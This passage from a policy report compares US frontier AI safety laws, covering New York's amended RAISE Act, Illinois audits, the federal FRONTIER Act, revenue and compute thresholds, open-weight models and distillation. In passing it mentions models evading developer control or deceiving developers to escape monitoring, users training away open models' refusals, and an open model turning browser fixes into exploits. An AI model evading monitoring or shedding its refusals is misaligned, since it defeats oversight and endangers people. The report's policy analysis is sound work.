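Hochul signed the original act on 19 December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it in the next session, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, so its cost test was in force for about a week at most. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

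The amendment replaced New York's definitions with California's almost word for word. It removed the $100 million cost condition and the clause on distilled models, and used the $500 million revenue test to identify large companies instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this as narrowing the group of developers with additional obligations.

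The amendment did remove companies like Birch from that group. At Heim and Koessler's price, Birch's training run would have cost about $210 million, making it a large developer under the original act. It would have had to publish a safety protocol and implement appropriate safeguards, and it could not have deployed a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A first violation could have cost it up to $10 million. Under the amended act, it must publish the seven basic facts and report incidents, but it faces no fine if it fails to do either.

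Conversely, the amendment extended the act to rich companies that train cheaply. If a manufacturer with $40 billion in revenue trained a model just above 10^26 operations for $80 million, the original act would not have covered it, but the amended act would impose every duty on it.

The main argument for the change was that it would align New York with California. Alignment does help developers, and Cooley expects that one compliance programme can largely serve both states, despite New York's shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its ownership disclosures. But alignment would have been an equally good reason for California to adopt New York's test, and it is not evidence that revenue is a better measure than training cost. New York also gave up a test that would have imposed the full set of duties on a heavily funded lab with no sales.

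The two laws still differ slightly in scope. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic research, and Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. California's law has no such exemptions, so a university that trained a frontier model there would be a frontier developer, and could be a large frontier developer if its revenue exceeded $500 million.

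### Illinois adds audits

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as substantially harmonised. Because developers usually offer their models nationwide, the firm thinks these laws now form a national standard in practice.

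The Illinois law restores the most expensive duty that California had dropped. Large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The boundary between the tiers matters more in Illinois than in California. In California, a company that becomes a large frontier developer mainly has to write documents and follow them, while in Illinois it also has to pay an auditor and give that auditor access. The audit requirement strengthens the case for exempting companies with modest revenue. It also strengthens the case for covering a company with little revenue but a powerful model, since an audit could uncover problems that the developer's own documents leave out.

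### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are behind the two main federal proposals. In June 2026 they released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), whose first title covers frontier AI. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the definition of a large frontier developer in a federal draft, apparently this one, largely follows the state laws.

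On 23 July, Reps. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It grew out of the June framework, and its requirements depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. As of early September, the bill had not advanced beyond referral to two House committees.

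The FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but identifies large developers differently from the states. According to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk, a large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, meets both of these conditions over the previous 36 months:

- it had more than $50 million in revenue;
- it spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

A higher tier covers "very large" developers. Large developers would need yearly independent audits and would have to publish a summary of each one.

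The spending condition resembles the one in Ball's draft statute. But the revenue condition would keep a company like Safe Superintelligence, which Ball wanted to cover, out of the large tier until it had earned $50 million. A company that already sells its models would usually meet the revenue condition, so whether it fell in the large tier would depend on its spending.

If PolicyRisk's summary is right, the revenue condition is hard to explain as protection for companies that could not afford to comply. The spending test already exempts companies that have spent less than $1 billion from the large tier, and a company that has spent at least that much can presumably pay an auditor. The bill's sponsors may instead have wanted to postpone the heavier duties until a company earns substantial revenue.

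The bill would also let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). The government could then stop covering some companies as 10^26 operations became routine. The Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds, even if a dangerous capability became affordable to companies below them. In the EU, the Commission can raise or lower thresholds.

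### Four companies under four tests

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic exceed all of these thresholds, so the choice of test makes little difference to them. It matters for companies that are large by one measure and small by another. The following figures are for four invented companies last year. Each has trained one large foundation model, without distillation, and operates in both California and New York. Revenue and spending include any affiliates. Training costs are calculated from Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations.

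| Company | Training compute | Cost of the run | AI revenue | Total revenue | AI research spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniper, a lab with no product | 3 × 10^26 | $210 million | None | None | $2 billion |
| Larch, a startup | 2 × 10^26 | $140 million | $300 million | $300 million | $700 million |
| Maple, a conglomerate | 1.2 × 10^26 | $84 million | $50 million | $40 billion | $400 million |
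| Oak, an established AI company | 5 × 10^25 | $35 million | $2 billion | $2 billion | $1.5 billion |

Anthropic gave no compute figure in 2025, so the column for that year treats a company as covered if it exceeds either Anthropic's revenue figure or its spending figure.

| Company | Anthropic 2025, money tests only | Anthropic 2026 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
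| Juniper | Covered | Covered | Covered | Basic duties |
| Larch | Covered | Exempt | Covered | Basic duties |
| Maple | Covered | Exempt | Exempt | All duties |
| Oak | Covered | Covered | Exempt | No duties |

No two of the tests give the same result for all four companies. The current state laws impose the full set of duties only on Maple, which has the second-smallest AI business and spends the least on AI research. Maple is in the upper tier because gross revenue includes the conglomerate's other sales. It could easily afford to comply, so the result is reasonable if the revenue test is meant only to measure whether a company can afford compliance. But Juniper can afford it too, and it publishes at most a few basic facts, even though it spends five times as much as Maple on AI research and has trained a model with two and a half times the compute.

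Oak has no duties in either state because its model was trained with half the threshold amount of compute. Its $2 billion in revenue suggests that many people rely on that model. Anthropic's 2026 test covers Oak because it lowers the compute threshold to 10^25. The European Union uses the same threshold and would presume that Oak's model poses systemic risk.

Larch is the kind of company lawmakers had in mind when they spoke of sparing startups. The original RAISE Act would have imposed its full set of duties on Larch, but that result depends on the price of computing. If the price had halved by the time Larch began training, its training run would have cost $70 million and the act would not have covered the company. Juniper's run would have cost $105 million at that price, just enough for the act to still cover Juniper.

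The FRONTIER Act would sort the companies in yet another way. If each company's revenue and spending had stayed constant over the past three years, Larch would have spent $2.1 billion in total and Maple $1.2 billion, so both would be at least large frontier developers and would need yearly audits. Juniper would have spent $6 billion, more than any of the others, but would stay out of that tier because it has no revenue. If meeting either of the bill's two conditions were enough, Juniper would need yearly audits too.

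## How much burden the exemption spares startups

SB 53's compute threshold already excludes companies that build on other developers' models, so its revenue test can help only startups that have trained a frontier model themselves. Those startups must still meet the law's basic duties, and the exemption spares them only the heavier ones.

### Startups that train at the frontier

In July 2025 a revenue test could have protected more companies than it does now. The amendments in the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection counted the computing power used for a model's original training run plus any later fine-tuning. On one reading, a startup that downloaded a frontier model and adjusted it slightly would have become the developer of a model above the computing threshold, and only its low revenue would have exempted it. By September, according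 to the committee's later analysis, a company counted as a frontier developer only if it had used, or intended to use, that much computing power itself. For an ordinary startup, this change probably mattered more than the increase in the revenue threshold.

Some of the bill's supporters thought small companies didn't need a revenue test. The Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor, told the committee in July that a bill with only the compute threshold would impose "no burden on smaller companies", because developers had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars or more to reach it. The committee added a revenue test to protect startups anyway. Anthropic later praised the bill for exempting smaller companies, which it called "less likely to develop powerful models". But that lower likelihood also limits how much burden the exemption can spare them, because it applies only to companies that train frontier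 models.

It is hard to name a real company that benefits from the exemption. The obvious candidates are Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral, the well-funded startups that WIRED named in July 2026. Each had raised many times Heim and Koessler's 2024 figure of about $70 million for training a model with more than 10^26 operations, but a company can also spend that money on salaries and smaller experiments. The article does not report that any of the three had trained such a model, so this evidence does not confirm that any of them is a frontier developer.

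xAI, the first company known to have passed the compute threshold, might not have qualified for the exemption either. It was young when it released Grok-3 in February 2025, but Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, so under SB 53 the two companies' revenue would probably have counted together.

The law will not make smaller frontier developers much easier to find, because the basic report they must publish does not have to state how much computation they used.

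### What compliance might cost

A fiscal analysis by the California Legislature estimated that an earlier version of SB 53 would cost the state's Department of Justice "in the low millions of dollars annually". That figure doesn't include developers' costs. Opponents called the burden on developers heavy and supporters called it minimal, but none of the letters quoted in the committee's two analyses gives a cost in dollars or staff hours.

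The burden is hard to estimate partly because SB 53 lets developers decide how much to promise. A developer that runs few tests can write a short framework, and the law will hold it only to what it wrote. If it promises that outside experts will check whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, it has to pay those experts. The safety work is therefore the expensive part, and a careful startup would do some of it without any law. The exemption saves that startup the cost of documenting the work and of doing anything extra it would have felt obliged to promise publicly.

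Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier companies already did, but it wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that this document is weaker than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, a startup could comply without matching the largest companies' voluntary policies.

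A large frontier developer that releases four frontier models in a year has nine scheduled tasks. It must review its framework once, write four summaries of its risk assessments and, on the law's default schedule, send the state four summaries of the risks from internal use. It must also handle any incident reports, explanations of changes to the framework and replies to worried employees.

Even without a sound estimate of the cost, we can ask how large it would have to be to matter. The table compares three assumed yearly costs with the price of the smallest frontier training run, the hypothetical startup Birch's $210 million run, and a $1 billion research budget. The middle figure would pay for ten people at $500,000 each.

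| Assumed yearly cost of compliance | Share of a $70 million run | Share of Birch's $210 million run | Share of a $1 billion research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 7.1% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| $20 million | 29% | 9.5% | 2% |

These shares probably overstate the burden, because the prices of the two runs leave out salaries and failed experiments. A cost of $20 million also seems far too high for a law that requires no audit. Unless the middle figure is badly wrong, the exemption saves a company like Birch a few percent of what it paid for one training run.

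For a startup, staff time may be scarcer than money. If a company with 30 employees assigns three of them to compliance, it diverts a tenth of its workforce, probably including someone who would otherwise have been testing its models. A large developer must also publish its risk summaries by the time it releases a model, so an unfinished document can delay a launch. For a startup about to run out of money, a delay of a few weeks could cost more than the staff who write the document.

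### What the opponents objected to

Much of the argument about startups began with SB 1047, which would have required far more than disclosure. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* of 6 August 2024, the National Venture Capital Association wrote that the bill could have "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation". It noted that more than 4,200 AI startups based in California had raised money since 2020. Hardly any of them could have come under the bill directly. Epoch AI's dataset contained no model trained with more than 10^26 operations until Grok-3, six months after the letter.

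Investors had better reason to worry that SB 1047 might later cover startups whose models were far below its initial threshold, because the bill would have created a state board with the power to change which models it covered. SB 53 mostly removes this worry, since only the legislature can change its thresholds.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed both SB 1047 and SB 53. The committee's analyses list it among the opponents of SB 53 but do not quote its reasons. It had earlier signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), along with the Chamber of Progress and six other organisations. The signatories objected that some of the bill's requirements went beyond the EU's AI Act, and that lawmakers had reduced CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, to a feasibility study. SB 53 does little better, since it provides only for a group to plan the cluster, and only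 if the legislature funds it. Cheap computing power might help a small developer more than relief from paperwork would.

The Chamber of Progress made the clearest case about startups in its July 2025 letter against SB 53. It argued that the required safety protocols would create "a heavy administrative burden that diverts critical resources away from innovation". An exemption directly addresses that objection. But in the same letter, the association also criticized a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which was not in SB 53. SB 1047 had such a threshold, so the association may have reused an old argument.

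The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet took almost the opposite view. In their September letter, they said the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size" and objected to exempting small developers with dangerous models. They also overstated the exemption by writing as if the bill applied only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

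The industry associations' opposition is therefore poor evidence that startups needed this exemption. The associations also represent many large technology companies, which gain nothing from a revenue test and may prefer that smaller competitors follow the same rules. Their argument may still be right, but they were not asking for relief for startups.

They called "a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error" excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. The exemption spares small companies any civil penalty, so it does resolve the complaint about penalties for them.

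The bargaining had mixed results for companies above the threshold. The July amendments would have capped the penalty for an unknowing, harmless violation at $10,000 and given first-time offenders 30 days to correct it. The September bill replaced this scale of penalties with a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on the severity of the violation. According to the three associations, it gave companies no time to correct mistakes. The July text would have better protected a company that has just crossed $500 million and publishes its first framework late.

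### Costs the exemption leaves in place

Differences between state laws can burden a small frontier developer despite the revenue test. A July 2025 Carnegie Endowment article warned that very different state approaches could create a "compliance patchwork", but said that states might also converge. The state laws have largely converged since, but Birch would still have to prepare for New York's shorter incident-reporting deadline.

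A single federal law, unlike a higher revenue threshold, would spare companies from having to follow several sets of rules. Anthropic told the California committee that it would prefer federal rules to differing state ones. In June 2026, however, it opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic had proposed. Until Congress did so, companies would still have to deal with several sets of rules.

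Startups may also bear some of their model suppliers' compliance costs, though this effect should be small under a disclosure law. A supplier with $10 billion in annual revenue that spent $5 million a year on compliance could recover the whole amount by raising its prices by 0.05 percent. A startup that spent $1 million a year on the supplier's models would pay an extra $500.

Restrictions on changing a model could hurt startups more. CalChamber and its allies wanted SB 53 to state that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified its model. In their July letter, they also argued that a developer can't be expected to report incidents in systems that other companies control. Without a clear end to its obligations, a cautious developer might limit fine-tuning or stop publishing its model weights, which would leave even startups with no duties under SB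 53 less free to build on its models.

Finally, a company loses the exemption once it grows past the threshold. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million. At the $100 million threshold the committee proposed in July, it would have been 5 percent. This is a better argument for the higher threshold than any the committee gave, but it depends on an assumed cost and on companies paying for compliance out of revenue. A startup with $40 million in sales and $2 billion from investors can pay out of its funding instead.

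### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is when an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The quotation appears in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), which strongly favours Sacks. He argued that Anthropic's lobbying threatened American AI startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that month and pointed to the exemption for smaller companies.

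The history of SB 53 supports Amodei on this point. Anthropic proposed an exemption for small developers on 7 July 2025. If it had wanted to burden small rivals, it could instead have supported the 8 July version of the bill, which had no revenue test.

But most startups do not compete with Anthropic. Companies that build products on existing models are its customers, or could be, so it would gain little by harming them. Sparing them is therefore weak evidence of how it wants the law to treat companies that train rival models.

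Anthropic said openly that it wanted the law to constrain those companies. In its September letter, it warned that without SB 53 developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete, and predicted that the bill would create "a level playing field". A level playing field would help Anthropic commercially, because it already pays for such programmes and would no longer risk losing business to a rival that dropped them. It is also a common public-interest reason for regulating an industry, so the letter is consistent with either motive. The law would have raised costs only slightly for Anthropic's largest rivals, which already followed similar practices.

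Amodei discussed Anthropic's motives again in a later exchange with Calvin about the company's draft federal bill. He listed decisions he considered evidence of good faith, including supporting SB 53, delaying the release of Claude Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. In thezvi's view, the decisions had cost Anthropic a great deal, which makes a purely selfish explanation less likely but does not show what the company hoped to gain from any particular law.

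The charge is more plausible for challengers just above the revenue threshold. A yearly cost of $5 million is 1 percent of revenue at $500 million and 0.01 percent at $50 billion. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg as acknowledging in 2018, when Congress was considering rules for Facebook, that a large company has the resources to follow more rules, while compliance "just might be harder for a smaller company getting started". Still, a cost of 1 percent is unlikely to drive out a company that can afford to train frontier models. Audits and compulsory security programmes would be a more serious obstacle.

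Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic, arguing for tougher state laws, told WIRED that he could hardly imagine a startup with $500 million in revenue. Maxwell Zeff, who wrote the article, named three well-funded startups that could become Anthropic's competitors. If Fernandez is right that startups won't reach $500 million, they will stay exempt and the rules can't exclude them. But if some could soon reach it, as Zeff suggests, they would take on the heavier duties at about the time they became serious competitors.

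Fernandez also gave a reason for regulating developers that fits poorly with any revenue test. Discussing open-source AI, he said coverage was "less of a question of the model construction and more of the model capabilities". By that standard, a startup with no sales should have the same duties as Anthropic if its model is as capable as Anthropic's best.

Some AI researchers suspect Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture in another way. In a June 2026 letter to the US government, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using distillation to copy its models' abilities. According to WIRED, these critics think Anthropic really wants a ban on Chinese models with published weights, which could send thousands of American businesses to Anthropic. Fernandez replied that Anthropic had not specifically targeted open-source models in any state legislation it had endorsed. An exemption from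 transparency rules would not protect a startup from losing a cheap model it depends on.

By August 2026 Sacks was attacking federal oversight of AI models as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where American drivers queue for their licences. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports his prediction that models would wait in long queues for testing and approval while China imposed no such constraint. The article sides with Amodei and repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's quip that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, though it acknowledges that California's law has made this less true.

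Waiting for approval could burden a developer far more than preparing the documents SB 53 requires, since its competitors could release new models in the meantime. Whether that would hurt startups depends on the exemption thresholds. Under those in Anthropic's June framework, Anthropic and its largest rivals would have to wait for approval, but a company with modest revenue and research spending would not.

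## Which risky developers the exemption leaves out

Exempting small developers does little harm if their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, as Anthropic assumed in 2025. Four kinds of developer might be exceptions: a laboratory with rich investors and no sales, a company whose revenue has just jumped, a foreign developer such as DeepSeek that publishes its models' weights, and a maker of distilled or unusually efficient models. The revenue test exempts only the first two. DeepSeek and the makers of distilled models generally use too little training compute to count as frontier developers, so lowering the revenue threshold would not bring them under the law.

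### A laboratory with investors but no customers

Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is the obvious example. It has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no product. If it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, it will be a frontier developer under SB 53, but it cannot become a large frontier developer while it and its affiliates have no revenue.

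A lack of revenue is some evidence of lower risk, because a company without customers has none who could ask its model for help with a biological weapon. But someone could still steal the model, or it could evade its developer's control. Large frontier developers must address both dangers in their safety frameworks, so the exemption removes the duties that matter most for a company without customers.

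The remaining duties are poorly suited to the laboratory. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, unauthorised access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign government could copy the laboratory's best model, and the laboratory would not have to report it to California unless someone was killed or injured. The bill's 8 July 2025 version counted any such theft, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The laboratory would have to report some cases of a model deceiving it to escape monitoring, even if nobody was hurt, but it would face no fine for failing to do so.

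Employees might speak up about risks instead, but the act protects only safety staff. Everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of violations of the act. A developer that isn't required to have a safety framework can violate few of the act's provisions, so its employees would have few such violations to report.

### A company whose revenue jumps

California and New York both apply their $500 million threshold to a developer's revenue in the preceding calendar year. Suppose a frontier developer earns $300 million in 2026, then more than $500 million in the first three months of 2027. It would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028, nine months after it passed the threshold.

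Until then, the developer could release any number of frontier models without publishing a safety framework or a summary of their risks. It would still have to disclose basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents, but it would not be fined for failing to do either.

Nine months is a long time in AI development. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 as released on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, eight and a half months later, with four other numbered versions in between. The two models are about 8 points apart on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

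Some models released in that period might never get a risk summary. A large developer must provide one when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, so a model released in December 2027 would not need one unless the company later changed it substantially. The framework due in January would still have to cover the model, because it applies to all the developer's frontier models.

Anthropic's own growth shows how such a jump can happen. Its annual run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025. If that rate had climbed steadily from $100 million a year earlier, Anthropic would have earned about $390 million in 2024. With SB 53 in force during 2025, it could then have counted as a smaller developer all year, from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to that of Claude Opus 4.5 in November. (Whether it would have been a frontier developer is less clear. Epoch AI puts Claude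 3.7 Sonnet at 3.3 × 10^25 operations, about a third of the threshold, and gives no figure for the later models.)

The delay has some merit because a company knows at the start of each year which duties it has, and the company in the example has nine months to write its framework. But a company that passes $500 million in mid-December has only two weeks, because SB 53 allows no grace period. A revenue test based on the most recent four quarters, with 90 days to comply, would handle both cases better. The company in the example would owe its framework by the end of June 2027, six months sooner than it does now, and the December company would have until the end of March.

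### DeepSeek and other open-weight developers

DeepSeek, which California's working group cited when it warned against thresholds based on company size, falls outside SB 53 because of its training compute rather than its revenue. Epoch AI estimates that its models were trained with far less compute than the law's threshold.

| Model | Developer | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^26 |
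|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 10% |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 15% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 66% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 500% |

Epoch AI rates the last three figures as speculative. If the estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is right, the model falls just short even of the European threshold of 10^25. On that estimate, training it did not make DeepSeek a frontier developer, so California's law does not require the company to disclose even basic facts about the model, whatever its revenue. Alibaba is in much the same position with Qwen3-Max, although its revenue is many times the $500 million threshold.

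DeepSeek's largest estimated training run grew about threefold in the 16 months between V3 and V4-Pro. At that pace, its largest run would reach 10^26 operations in early 2029. DeepSeek's revenue would not affect whether it is exempt until then.

It is also unclear whether either state's law would apply to a Chinese developer. New York's act requires a link to the state. Although California's act has no such requirement, Cooley notes that Californian courts generally presume that the state's laws don't apply outside it.

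Revenue is a particularly poor guide to the reach of an open-weight model, because people can download and run it without paying the developer. Users can also often train away such a model's refusals, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The institute's testers had little need to do this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because it refused hacking tasks only occasionally and complied when they kept asking. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

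The White House's voluntary framework has had a similar gap. It reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not extend to open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### How quickly open models catch up

The size of this gap in the law depends partly on how far open models trail the leading ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since the start of the year, up from three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Under this method, an open model can count as caught up even if it scores slightly lower. If open models had to score strictly higher, the average lag would be six months.

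The true gap could be larger for two reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, which compared models on private tests, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That figure may be too high, since third-party hosts sometimes run open models badly.

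AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because there were fewer network simulations than short tasks. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI's testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so the results may slightly understate what those models can do. The results don't cover biology. They also don't show whether open models will soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose gains in April were among the largest AISI had seen. An assessment of GLM-5.2 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and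 Innovation (CAISI) is compatible with AISI's results. CAISI rated the model as probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

A newer figure is slightly less favourable to open models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on its cyber index as of 16 October 2026, with GLM-5.3 in the lead. Lyptus Research had earlier estimated 5.7 months for offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The October figure gives reason to doubt that open models are steadily closing the gap, but it doesn't prove that the gap has widened again since July, because the groups used different tests.

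A model half a year behind the frontier can still be dangerous. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet shipped them to users.

All these figures describe open-weight models, some of which come from large companies such as Google and Alibaba, so they don't measure how far small companies trail large ones. But a startup can download an open model and build on it, so the lag is a reasonable guide to how soon small developers can have a given capability. These estimates put the lag at four to seven months, which is shorter than the nine months the company with the sudden revenue would have gone without a framework.

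### The RAISE Act's clause on distilled models

New York's original act tried to cover models that gain their abilities at low cost. Its definition of a frontier model also included any model produced by "knowledge distillation" from an ordinary frontier model, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The New York State Senate text defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

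*NY State has a new frontier model bill*, written by a supporter when Assemblyman Alex Bores introduced the bill, describes this clause as its biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of SB 1047. The drafters had DeepSeek in mind. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* says they wanted such a company to remain subject to the rules, and quotes an unnamed source reacting to the clause's removal: "They just let China off the hook."

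OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused DeepSeek of distilling their models. In February 2026, Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs had run campaigns to "illicitly extract Claude's capabilities", according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*.

Even if the accusations are true, the enacted clause would probably not have covered DeepSeek, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro costs about $6.8 million to train. That is enough for a distilled model to count as a frontier model, but a company would have needed to train 15 such models to pass $100 million and count as a large developer.

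The teacher model also had to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4o and GPT-5 were trained with fewer. If that is right, the clause would not have covered even a perfect copy of either model. New York would also have had to prove which model a foreign company had copied.

The clause would have mattered more for the leading companies' own products. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* gives OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as examples of cheaper models made through distillation. A large developer would have needed a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards before releasing such a model if the teacher was a frontier model and the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

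Opponents thought the clause was unworkable for open-source developers. The AI Alliance exaggerated when it argued that a covered developer would have to assess and mitigate every risk of any smaller model distilled from its own. The protocol had to describe tests of whether a model could help create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, which did not cover every small distilled model. But the difficulty was real, because a developer that publishes its weights can't easily predict what others will make from them.

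"Distillation" is also hard to define. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that developers now commonly use the technique to create synthetic training data, which differs somewhat from the method Google researchers devised in 2015 for image and speech models. New York's definition covered synthetic data because it included a larger model's output, but it did not say how much of that output a developer had to use for a model to count as distilled. If 2 percent of the training data came from a stronger model, the developer and the state could have disagreed about whether the clause applied.

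The March 2026 amendments deleted the clause covering distilled models. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* concludes that the law no longer covers these models, which is right unless a distilled model's own training exceeds 10^26 operations. The remaining definition treats similar methods unequally. Maldonado lists both distillation and pruning, which removes parts of an existing model, as ways to get a capable model cheaply. The laws count the original training run when a developer materially modifies an earlier model, so a pruned frontier model arguably remains a frontier model. A distilled model starts with its own weights, so the teacher model's training doesn't count.

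Federal lawmakers have treated distillation as theft. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to list foreign entities responsible for extracting American models and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions might deter some copying, but they would not reveal how the copied model behaves or whether its developer tested it.

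### Early warning from the leaders

The legislature justified watching only the most advanced systems on the grounds that this would alert policymakers and the public to serious risks. If dangerous abilities appear first at the largest companies, the public can learn of them from those companies' reports and prepare before smaller developers catch up. AISI also treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. If a leading developer disclosed in January that its new model could break into corporate networks, then on AISI's figures, companies would have until some time between May and August to strengthen their defences before a freely available model could do the same.

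This argument is good for dangers that appear first at the leading developers and later at others. Once five developers have reported that models can write working exploits, fifteen more reports may add little. The argument is weaker for a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which might reach a dangerous capability before the large companies do. It also doesn't apply to a developer's own conduct, since no one can learn from Google's framework whether a startup guards its weights. Published warnings may also be incomplete, because SB 53 lets developers redact their documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety.

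An early warning is most useful to people who can act within months, and legislatures are usually slower. SB 53 took effect almost a year after its introduction in January 2025. If lawmakers learned of a dangerous new capability from leading developers' reports and another law took as long, open models would probably have that capability well before the law took effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that rules for the largest companies would no longer be enough once dangerous capabilities had spread.

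In July 2025, SB 53 still included a provision that would have required the Attorney General to send the legislature a special report about dangerous developers that had few resources or were behind the frontier. The requirement extended to developers below the compute threshold, so DeepSeek could have prompted a report. The Attorney General would have had no power to bring the company under the law, but would have been responsible for warning the legislature about it.

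The enacted law keeps little of this beyond the acknowledgement in its findings, and it gives nobody that responsibility. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, may, but don't have to, send those reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature. For models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the act only encourages frontier developers to report incidents. It does not address companies that have never trained a frontier model.

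### What a spending test would add

A spending test would close part of the gap. For example, California could keep its compute threshold but impose the heavier duties on any frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the preceding year.

| Developer | Why it lacks the heavier duties now | Effect of the spending test |
|---|---|---|
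| Laboratory with no sales | No revenue | Covered the year after it spends more than $1 billion |
| Company with a sudden jump in revenue | Low revenue in the preceding year | Covered sooner, if it had already spent enough |
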